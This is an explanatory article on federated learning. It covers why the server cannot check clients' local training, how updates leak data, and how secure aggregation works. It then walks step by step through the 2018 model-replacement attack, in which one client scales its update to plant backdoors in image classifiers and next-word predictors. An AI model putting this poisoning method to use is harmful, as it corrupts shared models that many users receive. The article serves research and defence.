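# Why a federated learning server cannot control local training, and how malicious clients exploit this to plant backdoors

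## How a round of federated learning works

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to a set of clients, which may be phones or whole organisations. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change, and the server averages these changes into a new shared model. The server therefore cannot directly see how a client produced its change. Since 2018, researchers have argued over how far a dishonest client can exploit this, especially to plant hidden behaviour (a backdoor) in the model that everyone receives.

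McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and intended it for phones. A keyboard that suggests the next word learns best from what people actually type, because chat is quite different from Wikipedia and the other public text a company could train on instead. Typed text also needs no one to label it, since the word a person typed next is the right answer for the words before it. But it includes passwords and private messages.

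Hospitals have a similar problem. A disease may have many patients in total, but Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that their records are spread across many separate health systems, and that cost, privacy and regulation make the records hard to pool. Federated learning lets a shared model learn from all of those records while each hospital keeps its own data.

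### From selection to averaging

The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the data. The server holds the shared copy, called the global model. Training proceeds in rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a design for Google's Android phones that is a good guide to what happens in each round.

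A phone contacts the server when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as wi-fi, so that training does not slow it down or drain its battery. Tens of thousands of phones may contact the server in the same window. The server picks a subset, typically a few hundred, and tells the rest when to try again. Each selected phone downloads the current weights of the global model, a program, and instructions for running the program.

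Next comes local training, the computation that a client runs on its own data. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. The client takes a small batch of its examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would rise. It moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

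new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a client trains a toy model with a single weight, which starts the round at 2.0, using a learning rate of 0.1. If the gradient on the first batch is −0.25, the weight rises to 2.025, and if the gradient on the second batch is −0.15, it rises again to 2.04. A real client repeats this over all its batches, often making several passes through its data.

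The client then uploads its update, which is its locally trained model minus the global model it received. In the toy case the update is 0.04. The server waits for a limited time and ignores phones that report late. If too few report in time, it abandons the round. Some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

Last, the server combines the updates. The formula it uses for this is the aggregation rule, and the default is an average, which McMahan's group named federated averaging. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the work that first described the backdoor attack, wrote it like this:

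G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) × Σ (L_i − G(t))

Here G(t) is the global model at round t and L_i is client i's model after local training, so L_i − G(t) is that client's update. The sum runs over the m clients selected for the round, n is the total number of clients, and η (eta) is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves.

Suppose the one-weight model has n = 100 clients in all, of which the server selects m = 10, and η = 1. The global model stands at G = 2.0. Ten honest clients send these updates:

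0.12, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, −0.04, −0.06

The clients' updates sum to 0.40. The server multiplies the sum by η/n = 1/100 and gets 0.004, so the new global model is 2.004. The largest update, 0.12, moved the weight by only 0.0012. Averaging gives each client little influence as long as its update is of ordinary size, but the formula doesn't limit the size of an update, and the 2018 attack exploits this.

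If η equals n/m, which is 10 here, the server replaces the global model with the plain average of the ten local models, and the weight moves to 2.04. With η = 1, the weight moves only a tenth of that distance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the toy example's values of n, m and η for their image classifier, because training on that task converges only with a low η. For a word predictor with 83,293 clients, 100 of them selected per round, they set η to 800, about 96% of the value needed for full replacement.

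Other papers arrange the constants differently. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the amount of data it holds, while the formula above weights all clients equally. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) applies η to the combined update, so with plain averaging, η = 1 there corresponds to η = n/m here.

Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks may not produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, training each network on its own 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this second condition because every client in a round starts from the same global model.

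Long stretches of local training also reduce communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. In the 2016 experiments, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a baseline in which each client computes one gradient per round and sends it to the server.

The server repeats the round until the model stops improving or an engineer ends the training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, gives 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days as typical for phones. Users do not see the intermediate models. Engineers evaluate the finished candidates, test a promising one against its predecessor on some devices, and then release it in stages so they can withdraw it if problems appear.

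### Phones and organisations

The keyboard and the hospitals stand for two rather different kinds of system. Cross-device federated learning runs among thousands to billions of personal devices. Cross-silo federated learning runs among organisations, up to about a hundred of them. Avent and colleagues list the usual differences:

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | up to 10 billion | typically 2 to 100 |
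| Availability | a fraction of clients at any time, varying with the hour | almost all clients, almost always |
| Identity | the server keeps no client identifiers | the server can address each client by name |
| Participation | a client probably takes part only once in a training task | a client may take part in every round |

These differences change what an attacker can do. If an attacker controls one phone among hundreds of millions, the server may never select it and is unlikely to select it twice. An attacker who controls one hospital out of ten can contribute to every round and adapt as training goes on. Avent and colleagues therefore judge that a single malicious client may be insignificant in a cross-device system but could have an enormous effect in a cross-silo one. A result from one setting is weak evidence about the other, and many experiments use a hundred clients with ten per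 round, which matches neither setting well.

Both kinds are in use. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google trained a Japanese language model for Gboard, its Android keyboard, over 3,000 rounds and 38 days with 6,500 phones per round, and that 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. That training used Google's older system, which works as described above. Google now also trains Gboard models on a newer system, in which phones upload encrypted data and training runs on Google's servers, inside isolated hardware that the operator cannot look into. The paper also lists Apple's Siri and QuickType keyboard as products of federated learning, and mentions cross-silo systems that groups of hospitals and banks have built. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes a network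 of several hospitals with data from more than 50,000 patients, run by the company Apheris, and a new service in which each hospital trains locally and Apheris combines the parameters in a German cloud. Drug companies use federated learning on data they keep from competitors. According to Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson were to start training a joint model in September 2026, after an earlier shared model had learned from over 20,000 proprietary molecular structures. The Apheris figures are the company's own.

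### Heterogeneous data

A federated server cannot shuffle the training data and divide it evenly among clients, as engineers can in an ordinary data centre to give each machine a representative sample. Each client's data reflects one person's habits or one hospital's patients, and some clients hold far more data than others. Data that comes from a different distribution at each client is called heterogeneous or, in most papers, non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed").

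McMahan and colleagues state the difference exactly. Training looks for weights w that minimise the overall loss

f(w) = Σ (n_k/N) × F_k(w)

where F_k(w) is the average loss on the data of client k, n_k is the number of examples the client holds, and N is the number of examples held by all clients together. If someone dealt the examples out at random, each client's loss F_k would equal f on average, and every client would be pulling in roughly the right direction. With heterogeneous data F_k can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of f. A client that does its job perfectly may then return a model that is poor for everyone else.

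Researchers have to imitate the differences between clients' data in simulation. For their image classifier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues split 50,000 pictures randomly among 100 clients, giving each a different mix of classes. For their word predictor, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients, with an average of 247 posts each. They didn't have to create differences in this data because real people already write differently. They observe that local models tend to overfit their small datasets, drift away from the global model and perform poorly on their own, and that averaging the models offsets this.

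The ten updates in the toy example all come from honest clients, yet they range from −0.06 to 0.12, and two have the opposite sign from the rest. This variation makes it harder to detect a malicious client by looking for unusual updates, because honest clients can send them too.

### Backdoors and other poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting a model by interfering with its training. A backdoor makes a model behave as an attacker chooses on certain inputs and normally on the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues built two kinds. The first made the image classifier, which sorts pictures into ten classes such as cars and birds, classify green cars as birds. The second made the word predictor complete a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose, such as "Google" after "buy new phone from". An attacker might use the second kind to promote a brand or colour people's view of an event, and the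 researchers argue that even one suggested word can influence some users.

The attacker doesn't need to change the input in either example when the model is in use. An ordinary photo of a green car triggers the backdoor, whoever took it. Backdoors like these are called semantic backdoors. Others respond to an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels that the attacker must add to each picture.

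Two measurements describe how well a backdoor attack works. The first is accuracy on the main task, the one the model is meant to learn, which the attack should leave unchanged. The second is backdoor accuracy, which many papers call attack success rate. It is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants green cars labeled as birds, and the model labels 90 out of 100 pictures of green cars that way, backdoor accuracy is 90%.

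The two numbers can be almost independent. The image dataset in the 2018 experiments has only 30 pictures of green cars, compared with 50,000 training images. If a model got all 30 wrong but otherwise stayed the same, its accuracy on such data would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. The staged release before deployment is good at catching a model that has become worse for users in general, but it may well miss one that fails only on green cars.

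Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop it from learning at all. Engineers can see its effect in the accuracy figure they already watch. Avent and colleagues note that the line between untargeted poisoning and backdoors can blur, because a backdoor tied to a feature present in every test image would ruin the model's performance on all of them. The distinction usually holds, though, and it matters when reading the literature because many papers test a defence against only one of these aims. Avent and colleagues warn that defences designed for untargeted poisoning often fail against backdoors.

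Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. In data poisoning, the attacker alters a client's training data but not its training software. In model poisoning, the client alters its training procedure or the update itself.

In data poisoning, an attacker tries to influence the global model through training data alone, for example by typing the same advertising sentence into an unmodified phone a thousand times. The phone still uses the prescribed training program to compute its update from that data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training itself, for example with malware that takes over the keyboard's training software and rewrites what it sends. This attacker can send any numbers, including those that poisoned data would have produced, so model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning. Unlike data poisoning, it depends on the server's inability to check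 the client's work.

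## Why the server cannot check local training

Model poisoning is possible because federated averaging does not verify that a client's update came from the training the server asked for. The server cannot check this itself because the client's owner controls the machine that does the training, and the data stay on that machine, so the server cannot repeat the work. Many systems also hide each client's update to protect privacy. Even when the server can see the updates, honest ones differ so much that an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack. The clients may also be anonymous devices that the server picks at random and never selects again.

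A designer can let the server see individual updates, or admit only clients with known identities. The other three obstacles are much harder to remove, because they come from training on private, varied data on other people's machines, which is the purpose of federated learning.

### Instructions that a client can ignore

Google's server sends phones a plan, made up of a program and instructions, along with the global model. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, the plan specifies the criteria for choosing training examples from the phone's storage, how to divide them into batches, and how many passes, or epochs, to make through them. An unmodified phone carries out the plan, but whoever controls the phone's software can make it do something else.

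According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who takes over a client controls its training data, learning rate and number of epochs. The attacker can also edit the weights after training, before sending them, and can change any of this from one round to the next. In the toy example, the plan tells the client to train with a learning rate of 0.1. A compromised client could use 10 instead, minimise a different loss, or skip the training and make up a number, and the server would still receive one number.

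Google's engineers collect some evidence of what happens on the phones, which Bonawitz and colleagues describe as devices "that we neither control nor have access to". The phones send logs of when training started and ended, how long it took, how much memory it used and what errors occurred. Engineers have used these logs to find faults, such as phones that were training when they shouldn't have been. The logs are much weaker evidence against an attacker, because an attacker who has taken over the training software can also make it log a normal training run that never took place. Google asks Android to attest that the phone and its software are genuine, which makes tampering harder, but the server still doesn't observe the training.

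### Data the server cannot use to repeat the work

The owner's control of the machine would matter less if the server could redo the calculation, as it can in ordinary distributed training. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes the usual step, in which each machine draws a batch of examples and computes a gradient, and the system moves the weights in the direction opposite to the average of these gradients.

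A company that trains a model in its own data centre has the weights, the batch and the formula used to compute each of those gradients. If it suspects a machine, it can run the same batch on another machine and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

Recomputing works even when strangers do the training, as long as the data are public. Suppose volunteers train a model on public text, and a coordinator decides which volunteer gets which batch. The volunteers control their own computers, just as phone owners do, but the coordinator can recompute any step. If it rechecks a random 5% of the steps, a volunteer who falsifies 100 of them has about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of escaping detection. A volunteer who falsifies only one step escapes 95% of the time, so spot checks deter persistent cheating much better than a single falsification. To be sure of catching a single falsified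 step, the coordinator would have to recheck every step, which is possible but requires repeating all the training computation.

A federated server cannot recheck even one step, because it doesn't have the batch. The one-weight model shows what this costs. Let the model predict wx for an input x, and let the loss be (wx − y)²/2, where y is the right answer. The gradient is then

(wx − y) × x

Suppose w = 2 and the client holds a single example with x = 1, so the gradient is 2 − y. If the right answer y is 2.25, the gradient is −0.25, the same as the first gradient in the earlier toy example.

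Now suppose a client reports a gradient of −50, which is far larger in magnitude than −0.25. The server can solve 2 − y = −50 to get y = 52, and an honest client holding that value would report the same gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient becomes an update of 5. With 100 clients in all and η = 1, as before, that update moves the global weight by 0.05, more than twelve times as far as the ten honest clients moved it together.

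In this model, any gradient g, including −50, could come from an honest client with y = 2 − g. The server can distinguish a fabricated gradient from unusual data only if it has prior information about y. If y were a rating from 0 to 5, honest gradients would lie between −3 and 2, and the server could reject −50. The attacker could then send −3, which is what an honest client with a rating of 5 would send. A bound on y limits the size of a fabricated gradient, but the server still can't detect one within the allowed range.

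A classifier has a similar bound, because each label must come from a fixed set, but this doesn't help much against backdoors. The attack on the image classifier requires pictures of green cars labeled "bird", and both the pictures and the label are ordinary. Even if the server could confirm that a client had followed the plan exactly, it would not know whether the client's labels were true. Recomputing a step only checks the arithmetic, so a company that trains centrally also has to inspect its data, which it is able to do.

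Real updates contain thousands or millions of numbers, and some combinations of them may be impossible to produce from any dataset. To reject an update on these grounds, the server would have to show that no data the client might plausibly hold, processed in any order, could produce it. That search looks infeasible for a large network.

### Updates that give away the data

The simplest federated systems let the server inspect each update, but an update can reveal the data it was computed from. A word predictor, for example, stores a row of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and a training step produces gradients only for the rows of words that occur in the training text. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that used this to identify the words in a client's text, though not their order.

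Adding a second trainable number, b, to the one-weight model shows how an update can reveal an entire training example. The model now predicts wx + b. If the error is e = wx + b − y, the gradient is e × x for w and e for b. Suppose w = 2 and b = 0, and the client holds x = 3 and y = 10. The model predicts 6, so the error is −4 and the two gradients are −12 and −4. The server divides −12 by −4 to get x = 3, then subtracts the error from the prediction, 6 − (−4), to get y = 10.

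Larger models and batches mix the examples together, and researchers have been studying how far a server can separate them again. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues started with random noise in place of the client's picture and label, computed the gradient that this fake example would produce, and measured its distance from the real gradient. They then adjusted the fake example repeatedly to reduce the distance, until it became a near copy of the original picture. With a language model, they started from random words and recovered most of three sentences from a conference website.

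Their set-up favoured the attack because the networks had random rather than trained weights, and the researchers smoothed the image network to compute the derivatives they needed. But the result contradicted a common belief that gradients were safe to share. Adding enough random noise to the gradients to stop the attack reduced accuracy on one image task from 76.3% to 45.3%.

In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) then found a more reliable way to extract the label. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the standard loss, the gradient with respect to a class's score is p − 1 for the correct class and p for any other class, where p is that class's probability. For a single example, only the correct class has a negative gradient, so the signs reveal the label.

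Recent results are mixed. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends the division trick to batches. Each unit in a network's first layer responds to some examples and ignores the rest. If a unit responded to only one picture in the batch, dividing its two gradients gives that picture exactly. The server then subtracts that picture's contribution from the total gradient, which may leave another unit with only one unknown picture, and repeats the process. A server that followed the protocol and only inspected the gradient recovered 94 to 100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128. The network had two layers and fresh random weights, and the client returned the gradient from a single step. A phone that makes several passes over its data and sends the total change doesn't send such a clean gradient.

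Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) are more reassuring in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They tested guess-and-adjust attacks on modern image networks and concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" in realistic configurations, even when the client trains on one picture. Their conclusion doesn't cover servers that tamper with the model, attackers who already have a good model of what the client's data look like, or exact methods like the one from 2026, so the two results are compatible. According to *SPEAR++* (2025), which presents another exact method, it is "poorly understood" when such attacks pose a realistic threat, and that still seems fair.

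Designers and regulators both have to decide under this uncertainty. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's model weights, although the attack would not be easy. The project was not extended. The authority has since softened its position and treats federated learning more favourably where someone has assessed the specific risks.

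Even when an update leaks data, the server cannot check a client's work by recovering the data and rerunning the training. A client with no data can send −12 and −4. The server will then recover x = 3 and y = 10, an example that never existed, and the rerun will match perfectly. At best, the server might recover a picture and notice that its label is wrong.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation protects clients from this kind of leak. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, mostly at Google, designed the best-known protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). It relies on federated averaging needing only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

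Suppose clients A, B and C hold updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B agree on the mask 10, A and C on 7, and B and C on 2.

| Client | Update | Masks | What the client sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 10 + 7 | 20 |
| B | 5 | − 10 + 2 | −3 |
| C | 4 | − 7 − 2 | −5 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds 20, −3 and −5 and gets 12, the true sum, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. It learns nothing about A's update from the 20, since A would also have sent 20 if its update had been 11 and its masks had added up to 9. The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, like the hours on a clock, so that each masked value, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number in the range.

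A real update needs a separate mask for every weight. To avoid exchanging millions of random numbers, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed, from which both generate the same masks. The masks don't fully cancel if a phone drops out. If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server receives 20 and −3, which add up to 17 instead of 8. The extra 9 is the sum of the masks that A and B shared with C. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key into pieces and gives one to every other client. If enough clients remain, they can send the server their pieces of C's key, which the server can use to rebuild C's masks and remove them.

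But if C's message is merely late, the server could use the rebuilt masks to read C's update. Each client therefore adds an extra private mask, and an honest client never helps the server remove both kinds of mask for the same client.

Dropouts also add to the server's work. In the 2017 tests with 500 clients and updates of 100,000 numbers, the server computed for about two seconds when every client finished and 62 seconds when 10% dropped out. Google's 2019 system therefore runs the protocol in groups of at most a few hundred phones and adds up the group totals. Later protocols reduce this work in other ways. *DisAgg* (2026) describes one in which each client shares masks with only a few others, so the server's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients instead of its square.

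The protocol keeps honest updates private but doesn't ensure that every update is honest. Suppose C doubles its update from 4 to 8. It subtracts the same masks and sends −1, and the server gets a total of 16. The server cannot tell from that total that C lied. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues expected the server to notice an obviously malformed total and run the round again with other clients, but they gave doubling as an example of a change that would be hard to detect. Cryptographic proofs that each update lies within an allowed range can limit such changes, though the 2017 team judged them far too resource-intensive at the time.

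Hiding updates also means that if the server notices a wrong total, it can't tell which client caused it. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a loss of accountability. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no data of its own to test the combined model on, which makes a bad contribution even harder to notice.

Designers can leave out secure aggregation, and in Google's 2019 system engineers could switch it on for a given task. Without it, the server can inspect individual updates and try to filter out those that look odd. Even then, Google's design kept updates only in memory and stored nothing until it had combined them, so that no one could steal a log of individual updates. As a result, if someone discovers a backdoor a month later, there are no old updates to search for its source. A group of hospitals that trusts its server could keep such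 a log so that it could investigate, though this would weaken privacy somewhat.

### Odd updates from honest clients

Even if the server can see every update, it still has to decide what counts as suspicious. The ten honest updates in the earlier toy round averaged 0.04 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.12. Suppose a malicious client joins them and sends 0.11 to push the weight upwards. The average rises to about 0.046. The three updates furthest from this average are −0.06, −0.04 and 0.12, all from honest clients. If the server discarded these three as the most unusual, it would still keep the attacker's update.

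Experiments with real variation between people show a similar spread. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to recognise digits written by 3,383 people, with about 100 images from each, and treated each writer as a client. It measured the length of each update, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. The server selected 30 clients per round, so a rule that rejected every longer update could have excluded up to three honest clients each time. Digit recognition is a mild case because people agree on what a 7 is, whereas when predicting text, two people may finish the same sentence in quite different ways.

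A rule that keeps only typical updates often excludes the clients whose data is most useful. A hospital that treats an unusual group of patients will send an unusual update, but the other hospitals may have wanted it in the project because it treats those patients. Excluding such clients would lose much of the benefit of training on many clients' data.

This obstacle comes from the data, and no choice of protocol removes it, though its size varies. If every client held a random sample of the same data, honest updates would cluster more tightly, and a large deviation would be much better evidence of an attack. Andreina and colleagues point out that older methods for tolerating faulty machines rely on that assumption, which is unrealistic for most uses of federated learning. More data per client would also help, because random differences between clients shrink as their datasets grow, but lasting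 differences between people or hospitals would remain.

### Clients the server does not know

A server that knew its clients could compare each client's updates over time and exclude clients that misbehaved. Google's phone system does without this because Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, which rules out checking who the user is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mention crowd-sourced projects that are even more open, accepting anyone who runs the learning software, including a modified version.

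Random selection makes it even harder to build a history of each client, because a phone in a large population may take part only once. The number of attackers also changes from round to round. In the handwriting experiment, Sun and colleagues considered a case in which attackers control 3.3% of the clients, or about 112 of the 3,383. With 30 clients per round, there would be one attacker per round on average, but about 36% of rounds would contain none and many others would contain two or more. The server doesn't know which rounds are free of attackers, so it can't use one round as a clean standard for judging the next.

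Random selection hinders the attacker too. For phones, Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic system might have 10 million clients or more and select 100 to 1,000 per round. If the server selects 1,000 out of 10 million, an attacker with one phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected in any given round. The attacker can't choose the round and may wait for weeks.

Organisations that train a model together rarely choose to be anonymous. The members of a hospital network, for example, know each other, have probably signed contracts, and can expel or sue a member that cheats. This deters a hospital from cheating on purpose, but it is much less effective against an intruder who has secretly taken over the hospital's computers, because the hospital then believes its updates are honest. The server knows which hospital sent an update but still cannot repeat the training that produced it,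 and an unusual update may be the result of unusual patients.

### What the server does control

The server still controls much of what happens outside local training. It supplies the starting model, chooses among the clients that connect, and decides how to combine what they send. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the aggregation rule or the training on honest clients. The server can therefore limit any client's influence without knowing whether that client is honest. It can also discard a round and restart from the previous model.

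The server can test the finished model without any client's cooperation. But Andreina and colleagues stress that only the attacker knows which inputs trigger the backdoor, so the server cannot measure backdoor accuracy. They also found that planting a backdoor can change the model's errors on other inputs. A test can look for these changes, although an attacker can try to keep them small.

| Stage | What the server controls | What it does not control |
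|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The weights and the training plan it sends out | Whether a client follows the plan |
| Selection | How many clients take part, and which of those that connect | Who runs an anonymous client, and whether an attacker has taken it over |
| Local training | Nothing directly | The data and labels, the loss, the learning rate, the number of epochs |
| Upload | The deadline, and whether to use secure aggregation | The numbers in the update |
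| Aggregation | The aggregation rule, including any limit on a client's influence | How much of the combined update comes from honest training |
| Release | Which tests to run, and whether to release the model | Which inputs the attacker has chosen |

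## How one malicious client can replace the shared model (2018)

The averaging formula does not limit the size of a client's update. In July 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues at Cornell Tech showed that a single compromised client can use this to replace the global model with its own backdoored model. In this attack, which they called model replacement, the client multiplies its update to make it larger, and one such update in one round can be enough.

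### What the attacker controls

The attack assumes that the attacker chooses a client's data, training settings and final weights, and can change them from round to round. The attacker cannot change the aggregation rule, the training on honest clients, or any checks the server runs on incoming updates. Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the training data but not the training process. Here the attacker fully controls the training, but only on one or a few clients.

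The attacker wants to plant the backdoor without harming the main task, and wants it to last for many rounds because the server keeps training with honest clients after the attack. If the server can inspect individual updates, the attacker's must also look ordinary to detectors, and the researchers developed a way to do this.

### Why averaging dilutes poisoned data

The simplest attack changes only the training data. The attacker labels pictures of green cars "bird" and mixes them with correctly labeled pictures so that the model learns to misclassify only green cars. The client then trains as instructed. Its local model contains the backdoor, but the server averages that model with many others that don't.

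The one-weight model shows how much of the attack survives. As before, there are n = 100 clients in all, the server selects 10 per round, η = 1, and the global model stands at G = 2.0. Suppose that the attacker's trained model, which contains the backdoor, is X = 2.5. One of the ten selected clients belongs to the attacker, and the updates of the nine honest clients sum to 0.02. The attacker's update is X − G = 0.5, so the server computes

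2.0 + (0.02 + 0.5)/100 = 2.0052

The attacker has added 0.005 to the weight, which is 1% of the distance it wanted to cover.

The attacker could try again whenever the server selects its client. Each attempt would close 1% of the remaining gap, so getting halfway would take 69 selections, or about 690 rounds if the server picks the client in one round out of ten. That assumes honest clients never move the weight back, but they do, because nothing in their data pushes it towards 2.5. In the Cornell experiments, the global model quickly lost a backdoor that came from poisoned data alone, and the attack progressed very slowly even when the server selected the attacker often. Selecting more clients per round weakened the attack further.

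### Scaling the update

Model replacement starts from the result the attacker wants and works backwards to the update that would produce it. Write U for the attacker's update and H for the sum of the honest updates in the same round. The aggregation formula is then

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) × (U + H)

The attacker wants G(t+1) to equal X. Putting X on the left and solving for U gives

U = (n/η) × (X − G(t)) − H

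The attacker knows G(t), because the server has just sent it, and X, because it trained X. It doesn't know H, because the other clients are computing their updates at the same time. Late in training, however, the global model already fits what the clients' data have in common. What remains in each honest update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, and these differences largely cancel in the sum. The attacker can therefore treat H as zero:

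U ≈ (n/η) × (X − G(t))

The factor n/η is the scaling factor, which the paper writes as γ (gamma). In the toy example it is 100. The attacker multiplies its update of 0.5 by 100 and sends 50, and the server computes

2.0 + (0.02 + 50)/100 = 2.5002

The server has applied its own formula correctly, and the new global model is the attacker's model to within 0.0002.

Substituting the attacker's update back into the aggregation formula shows where the small error comes from:

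G(t+1) = X + (η/n) × H

The new global model is X plus the step that the honest clients would have caused anyway. If their updates had summed to 0.40, the new weight would have been 2.504, which is close to 2.5. The attack therefore works even if the honest updates don't cancel exactly, as long as their combined step is too small to undo the change from G to X. Early in training that step is much larger, and it may overwrite the backdoor.

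The scaling factor does not include the number of clients per round, so selecting more honest clients doesn't dilute a scaled update as it dilutes poisoned data. The extra clients only add terms to H. The researchers acknowledge that an earlier paper on faulty participants had mentioned that one participant could replace the model, but the attacker in that paper wanted to stop training from converging, while the attacker in the 2018 work wants the model to converge and work well.

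Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know n or η can start with a low factor, raise it each time it is selected, and measure backdoor accuracy on the next global model. An attacker with one phone in a large population is unlikely to be selected often enough to do this. But the factor doesn't have to be exact. A factor of 50 would move the toy weight halfway, to 2.25, and the word predictor in the experiments reached high backdoor accuracy with factors well below the full 100. Factors above 100 did not ruin its accuracy on the main task either. This tolerance is an experimental finding about that network. The algebra doesn't guarantee it, since a factor of 200 would push the toy weight to 3.0, past its target.

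When the server selects several compromised clients in the same round, they can split the malicious update among themselves. Two clients in the toy example could send 25 each, and the sum would be the same.

On some servers, an attacker can also gain influence by claiming to have more data, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the number of examples it holds, which the client reports itself. If nine honest clients report 100 examples each and the attacker claims 9,900, the attacker's update receives about 92% of the weight in the average. Equal weighting, which the Cornell formula uses, prevents this but doesn't stop an attacker from scaling up its update.

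### Two simulated systems

Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated the attack on the image classifier and the word predictor described earlier. Both simulations ran on a single server, which trained the clients' models one after another. They let the global model nearly finish training before they attacked it.

| | Image classifier | Word predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50,000 small pictures (CIFAR-10) | Reddit posts from November 2017 |
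| Weights in the model | 2.7 million | 10 million |
| Clients in total | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 100 |
| Honest local training | 2 epochs, learning rate 0.1 | 2 epochs, learning rate 20 |
| Attacker's local training | 6 epochs, learning rate starting at 0.05 | 10 epochs, learning rate starting at 2 |
| Scaling factor | 100 | about 100 |
| Rounds before the attack | 10,000 | 5,000 |
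| Main-task accuracy at that point | 92% | 19% |

The model's accuracy of 19% is close to the ceiling, which the researchers put at about 20%. The ceiling is low because the model has to pick the next word out of 50,000, and people's next words are hard to guess. Backdoor accuracy can go much higher because the attacker wants one fixed word after one fixed phrase.

The researchers tried three backdoors on the image classifier. Each made the model classify certain cars as birds: green cars (30 pictures in the dataset), cars with racing stripes (21), or cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes (12). In each case the attacker trained on all but three of these pictures, along with as much ordinary data as any other client. The attacker needed the ordinary data because its model, X, would replace the whole global model and so had to classify everything else correctly too.

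For the word predictor, the attacker took ordinary text and replaced the end of each passage with the trigger sentence and the chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is delicious". The attacker computed the loss only at the last word, instead of at every word as in normal training. This taught the model to complete the trigger with the chosen word and changed little else, which helped preserve accuracy on the main task.

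In the image experiment, the researchers made the attack easier by removing the green cars and the other special pictures from the honest clients' data, so no honest client was training the model to label them correctly. They report that the removal was not essential, but that the backdoor fades faster when honest clients hold similar pictures. They also measured backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of only three pictures, which they had kept back. A score near 100% therefore shows that the backdoor worked on variations of three photographs, and is weaker evidence that it works on green cars in general.

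### What one update achieved

In the first set of tests, the server selected one compromised client in one round, and the researchers tracked the global model for the next 95 rounds. Backdoor accuracy rose to almost 100% immediately after the attack, then declined at a rate that depended on the backdoor. Accuracy on the main task didn't fall. Data poisoning in the same setting didn't introduce the backdoor at all.

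One update could also carry several backdoors. The researchers trained a word predictor on ten trigger sentences at once, with endings that included "Google", "Bing" and "Jamaica". After one scaled update, the global model reached at least 90% backdoor accuracy on every sentence, and its accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1%. Adding more backdoors gave the update a larger norm, which would make it easier to notice if the server could see it.

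Model replacement also worked with an artificial trigger. The researchers added a fixed pattern of pixels to pictures and trained the model to classify any picture with the pattern as a bird. Data poisoning left backdoor accuracy at 10%, the level expected by chance, since a tenth of the pictures show birds. For model replacement, the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary pictures to stop its model from classifying almost everything as a bird, compared with the 640 it used for each of the other image backdoors. A real client in a population of small users probably wouldn't have 20,000 pictures unless the attacker supplied them from elsewhere.

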